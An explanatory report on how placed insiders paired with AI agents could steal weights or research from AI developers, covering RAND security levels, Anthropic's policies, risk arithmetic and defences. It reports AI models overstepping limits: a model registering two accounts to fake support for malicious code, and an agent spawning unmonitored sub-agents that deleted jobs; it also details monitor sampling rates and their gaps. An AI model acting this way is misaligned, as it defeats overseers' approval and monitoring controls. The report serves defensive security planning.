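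If this worked, the operatives would not need to get an impostor through an interview or keep him in a job. A competent person would get a real job honestly and might unknowingly give the operatives access to the new employer. Validin's chief executive, Kenneth Kinion, points out that applicants may also be slow to report anything odd because many don't want their current employer to know they are looking elsewhere. That employer may also be an AI company, which would be exposed as soon as the applicant opened a malicious file on a work computer.

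Kinion did not know of any victims when CNN published its report. Infecting an applicant's own computer would not necessarily get the attackers into a laboratory, because a careful employer gives new staff a clean laptop and blocks personal machines from its network. The attackers would then have to wait for the new employee to make a mistake, such as signing in to a work account from the infected computer at home.

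## Threat models and defences for AI developers

No public case shows a placed worker using an AI agent to steal from an AI developer. A company can prepare for such a theft by using a threat model to list the steps a thief would have to complete and find the ones it could block. The numbers in these models come mostly from expert judgement, because known thefts are too rare to give reliable rates.

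### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the usual starting point, sorts attacks into five levels. The levels describe operations, not groups, so one intelligence agency might run a level 4 operation against one company and a level 5 against another.

| Level | Typical attackers | Rough upper limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
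| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Each level has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 should be able to stop most attacks up to level 3, but not those by a leading intelligence agency.

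RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and two specialised in insider threats. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the team identified 38 distinct ways to attack. The experts estimated how feasible each would be for attackers at each level, then discussed the estimates in workshops. The published scores are useful for comparing attackers, but they are rounded averages of opinions rather than measurements, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

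RAND's earlier report considered only the theft of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, applies the same approach to the ideas and techniques behind AI progress. It sets out 44 ways to attack and five levels of protection. These insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A placed worker without access to the weights may still hear such insights in a meeting.

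In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of a standard for AI data centres at the top security level, SL5. They define SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions. The wording is cautious, probably because a company can't test itself against attackers whose methods are years ahead of public knowledge.

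### Where AI could move an attacker up a level

RAND's levels combine several resources, and AI supplies some of them, most clearly labour, much better than others. One person with capable agents may now do work that used to take a team, which could move a level 2 attacker towards level 3. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) states that investigators can no longer rely on an operation's sophistication to tell who is behind it.

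Even an amateur with a $1,000 budget could pay for five typical successful runs on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, but would first need a model that does not refuse to help.

RAND counts access among an attacker's resources at level 3. A worker placed at an AI developer can supply that access, which AI can't easily do. With a capable agent, he might have the access and most of the labour needed for a level 3 attack, even if neither he nor his managers had a criminal syndicate's experience.

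The step from level 3 to level 4 depends more on things that AI doesn't provide. A state can intercept communications, protect its hackers from prosecution and put pressure on an employee's family, which a criminal can't do even with an excellent AI agent. States can also use agents, so AI may make attacks at every level more dangerous without changing the order of the levels.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources more capable. He led RAND's 2024 study, whose experts gave their scores before today's AI agents existed, so a developer that still uses those scores may underestimate what weak attackers can do.

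### What Anthropic promises and what it excludes

Anthropic publishes a list of changes to its security policy, so outsiders can see how the policy's treatment of insiders has developed. Other laboratories have their own policies, which may treat insiders differently.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required these safeguards to protect the model's weights from criminals, corporate spies, ordinary employees and states using broad, untargeted methods. It did not require protection against "sophisticated" insiders or insiders compromised by a state.

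The policy defined a sophisticated insider as one who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. This definition was based on access, so a placed worker who met it would count as sophisticated even if unskilled. One working for North Korea would presumably count as state-compromised in any job.

Anthropic explained in the list of changes that it was mainly worried about many people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that it thought a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. It also thought that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights.

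Both reasons are open to challenge. A thief could publish the weights, which would give many people an unguarded model. And if an agent can supply the missing skill, the number of employees capable of theft could grow to include those who have access but would not have known how to use it.

The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, no longer includes the exclusion or any list of attackers that ASL-3 must or need not stop. But Anthropic still applies the exclusion in its August 2026 Risk Report, which puts sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of unknown flaws, outside the scope of the ASL-3 protections, according to a security blog's account of the document, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

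The July policy recommends stronger protection for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams. It calls for security roughly at RAND's SL4 and controls on every insider, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to these measures unilaterally. But if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its rivals, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety.

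Anthropic's own plans are more modest. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, it aims to make a "strong majority" of the security improvements on a list by July 2027. By January 2027, it wants central records of all critical development work and AI that searches them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. It has also built prototype environments to find out how much productivity its staff would lose under extreme security. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate top-level research as soon as early 2027, which might be before it finishes strengthening its systems.

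These are goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. RAND studied how governments enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries and concluded that an effective system needs verification and enforcement as well as requirements.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose that a group has a 20 per cent chance of placing a worker at an AI developer, that a placed worker has a 10 per cent chance of getting useful access, and that a worker with useful access has a 5 per cent chance of stealing something important. The group's overall chance of success is:

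0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001

That is one in a thousand. If AI tripled each chance, the result would be:

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.027

The overall chance has risen 27-fold, although no single chance has more than tripled. These numbers are invented, but real ones would multiply in the same way.

It also helps the defender. If strict limits on access keep the middle figure at 0.1, tripling the other two raises the overall chance only to 0.009. If the limits cut it to 0.01, the overall chance can't exceed 0.01, however good the group becomes at placing workers and stealing. A developer that can't judge how much AI helps an attacker can still cap the risk this way, provided the control works and the thief can't bypass it.

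The result depends heavily on estimates of quantities that nobody has measured well. If each original estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the true answer could lie anywhere between about one in 27,000 and one in 37, a range that a single precise figure would hide.

The chances are also correlated across groups. Suppose half of all groups are strong, with chances of 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09, and half are weak, with chances of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. The averages are still 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, but the average overall chance is about 0.003, three times the original answer. Almost all of it comes from the strong groups. A developer that multiplied the averages would underestimate its risk.

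The error can also go the other way. If AI mainly helps with the jobs that have the least access to weights, workers would be more likely to be placed, but those placed would be less likely to have useful access.

The calculation covers one attempt. A group that made 100 independent attempts, each with a one in a thousand chance of success, would have about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance per attempt were 0.027, this would rise to about 94 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a developer that catches one placed worker will look for others. But AI could still increase the risk just by making attempts cheaper.

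SaferAI, a French non-profit, published more elaborate models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. It divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they cause. To get these estimates, SaferAI gave AI systems' scores on hacking tests to human experts and to language models acting as experts, and asked what the scores implied for real attacks. A computer simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

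The assumptions in SaferAI's method are explicit, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes. The weakest step is probably inferring real attacks from test scores, because the experts had little evidence on how the two are related. The risk models cover cyberattacks in general, so an AI developer would have to add its own figures for hiring and access.

### Do the two threats reinforce each other?

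In principle, a worker placed inside an AI developer could give an AI agent access it lacks, and the agent could then do the technical work that is beyond the worker's skill. This is an inference rather than an empirical finding.

Speed may matter as much as skill, because the worker risks exposure every week. If an AI agent could find and copy the target within days, the worker would not have to seem competent for long, and the group could use people who would fail their first performance review.

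However, new employees usually have little access. An agent that starts from a web developer's account may find a route to the weights, but a well-designed network should have few such routes. If an attempt fails, the group could also lose the job and its wages.

Automated activity may also stand out, because junior employees don't normally test hundreds of internal systems at night. A worker who uses the company's own AI tools will leave records of his requests, and one who brings his own agent may have to install software that the company blocks. A low-skilled insider may also lack the knowledge to notice when the agent is about to expose him.

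AI developers may find such activity harder to spot than other companies do, because their engineers run agents all day. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing in the summer of 2026. ai.rud.is describes a smaller incident at Anthropic, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive computing cluster. That agent started others that ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitoring system covered the agents, and Anthropic noticed them only because of the deletions. It believes the deletions were a mistake but has no record that would confirm this.

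The combination of worker and agent seems most dangerous at a developer that gives new staff broad access and doesn't closely watch what its agents do. If either condition is missing, combining the two adds much less danger.

### Checking who does the job

A group has to get its worker hired before he can steal anything, and the person who does the job is often not the one who attended the interview. Checks at this stage work best if they cover both the applicant's identity and what happens after the offer.

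The FBI and its partners give no figures for how many placed workers would be stopped by strict identity checks and in-person interviews. A group can send a proxy to an interview, but it has to find someone who looks like the photo on the documents, can travel and will risk arrest. A group that sends out dozens of applications a day can't find such a person for each one.

The employer also needs to confirm that the person who passed the interview is the person who does the work. Welling and colleagues suggest that new employees collect their laptops in person from a colleague, or at least show photo identification on delivery. A manager could also hold an occasional unscheduled video call and ask the employee to explain recent work. An impostor would then have to produce the same face, voice and knowledge every time, which is much harder than doing it once.

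Welling and colleagues warn that dismissed workers may apply again under new names, with inside knowledge of the team and the job. They recommend checking new applicants against delivery addresses, bank details and work samples from earlier cases. A company also has to ask its staffing agencies and other vendors to make these checks, since they may do the hiring.

These checks have drawbacks for honest people. Travelling to an interview is hardest for applicants who live far away, have a disability or care for children, and a company that hires worldwide may lose some of them. Comparing faces between calls means storing biometric data, which could leak. Some people avoid video for reasons unrelated to fraud.

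Fair-hiring laws also forbid American employers to treat applicants differently because of their national origin, and immigration law forbids them to demand more documents than required to confirm someone's right to work. Welling and colleagues therefore advise companies to apply the same checks to everyone in similar jobs and to act on objective signs, such as mismatched documents or unexplained locations. An employer that questions only applicants with Korean names would break the law and miss workers who use stolen American or Ukrainian identities.

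### Limiting what one employee can take

Access controls are attractive because they work against placed workers, honest employees who turn to theft, and outsiders who steal a login, even when the company doesn't know which of these it faces.

The simplest defence is to give new staff only the access their jobs require. Anthropic (2026) lists controls it planned in October 2024, including several levels of clearance, separate compartments for different secrets, and research tools that don't give direct access to the weights. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require reading the weights freely, so a company can offer an interface that makes the weights hard to copy.

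Research ideas are harder to restrict, because colleagues need to discuss them. Keeping secrets from staff may also make the company less accountable. Anthropic used to promise that all regular staff would see its full risk reports. Since July 2026 it has promised only that at least 200 employees will, partly because the company has grown. The others get a version with a few details removed. A placed worker will probably see less, but so will an honest employee who might have noticed a danger.

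Under two-person approval, nobody can reach the weights without a colleague's agreement. If the colleague wrongly approves one malicious request in five, the chance of theft in the invented example falls from 0.05 to 0.01, as long as the thief has no other route. The protection depends on the colleague being a real and independent person. In the second honeypot run by Eldritch and García, each placed worker recommended the next, so a group might place both the requester and the approver.

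An agent has already tried to fake an approval. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute tested models with access to the live internet, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to hide malicious code in an open-source project. According to ai.rud.is, the model registered two accounts, proposed the change from one and used the other to make the change look supported. A company's internal accounts should be harder to obtain, but the company still needs to make sure that an agent can't use an employee's account to give approval.

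Limits on outgoing data rely on the size of the weights. A frontier model may fill several terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about half an hour at one gigabyte a second, but more than two days at ten megabytes a second, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic lists these limits among ten controls in its August report, along with two-person approval, approved software lists and hardware security keys. It has withheld its caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't judge how well those six work. The limits also slow down legitimate transfers, and they don't prevent the theft of small files, such as a short description of a training method.

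Vendors can weaken all of these controls. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, ai.rud.is reports. For about two weeks, the key gave access to models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and says nobody reached the weights or customer data. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who used Anthropic's human feedback platforms over the preceding year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most had no access to secrets, but such a large group must be easier to join than Anthropic's own staff.

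### Monitoring employees and their agents

Monitoring is the main defence against someone who has passed every check and is using access their job requires. Its value depends on how much the company records and whether anyone reviews the records.

Anthropic checks some of its internal AI traffic only by sampling. The monitor that reads both requests and answers covers 25 per cent of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If a monitor samples each request independently at a rate *s*, the chance that it sees at least one of *n* suspicious requests is:

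1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

At a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent, the monitor has about a 10 per cent chance of sampling at least one of 50 suspicious requests and an 86 per cent chance with 1,000. At 25 per cent, it has a 94 per cent chance with only ten. Light sampling may therefore catch a long campaign but will usually miss a short one. The monitor must also identify the requests it samples as suspicious. Anthropic designed the system mainly to catch misbehaving models, but a placed worker who used the company's agents would produce the same kind of traffic.

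Outside testing can find gaps in a developer's defences before a thief does. In early 2026, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The exercise is some of the best public evidence on a developer's internal defences, although it does not show how many thefts the monitoring would stop.

Heavy monitoring reduces everyone's privacy. If a company records every message, employees may avoid raising concerns in writing or leave for a competitor. The company can reduce these harms by monitoring access to a few critical systems more closely than ordinary conversation. Anthropic's 2024 plans also included decoys, such as fake model weights. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to open a decoy, so decoys should produce few false alarms, and monitoring them requires little information about what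 else employees do.

### Banning accounts

AI model providers can take away a tool that both placed workers and hackers use. They can ban an account as soon as they recognise misuse, without knowing who owns it or where the owner works.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much bans reduce theft. Anthropic's ban on a group of fake recruiters in 2024 did not stop their attacks, and a banned attacker can switch to a stolen API key, another provider or an open-weight model. A ban probably delays a careful group by a few days and may stop a careless novice for longer. It could disrupt a placed worker more than either if he depends on AI to answer his colleagues the same day.

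Providers would catch more attackers if they could compare requests over time, because each request in an intrusion may look harmless on its own. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only in this way, and that it intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some customers now pay for Anthropic to keep none of their data. With 30-day retention, they would have to trust it with confidential documents and code, which anyone who broke into Anthropic could also steal.
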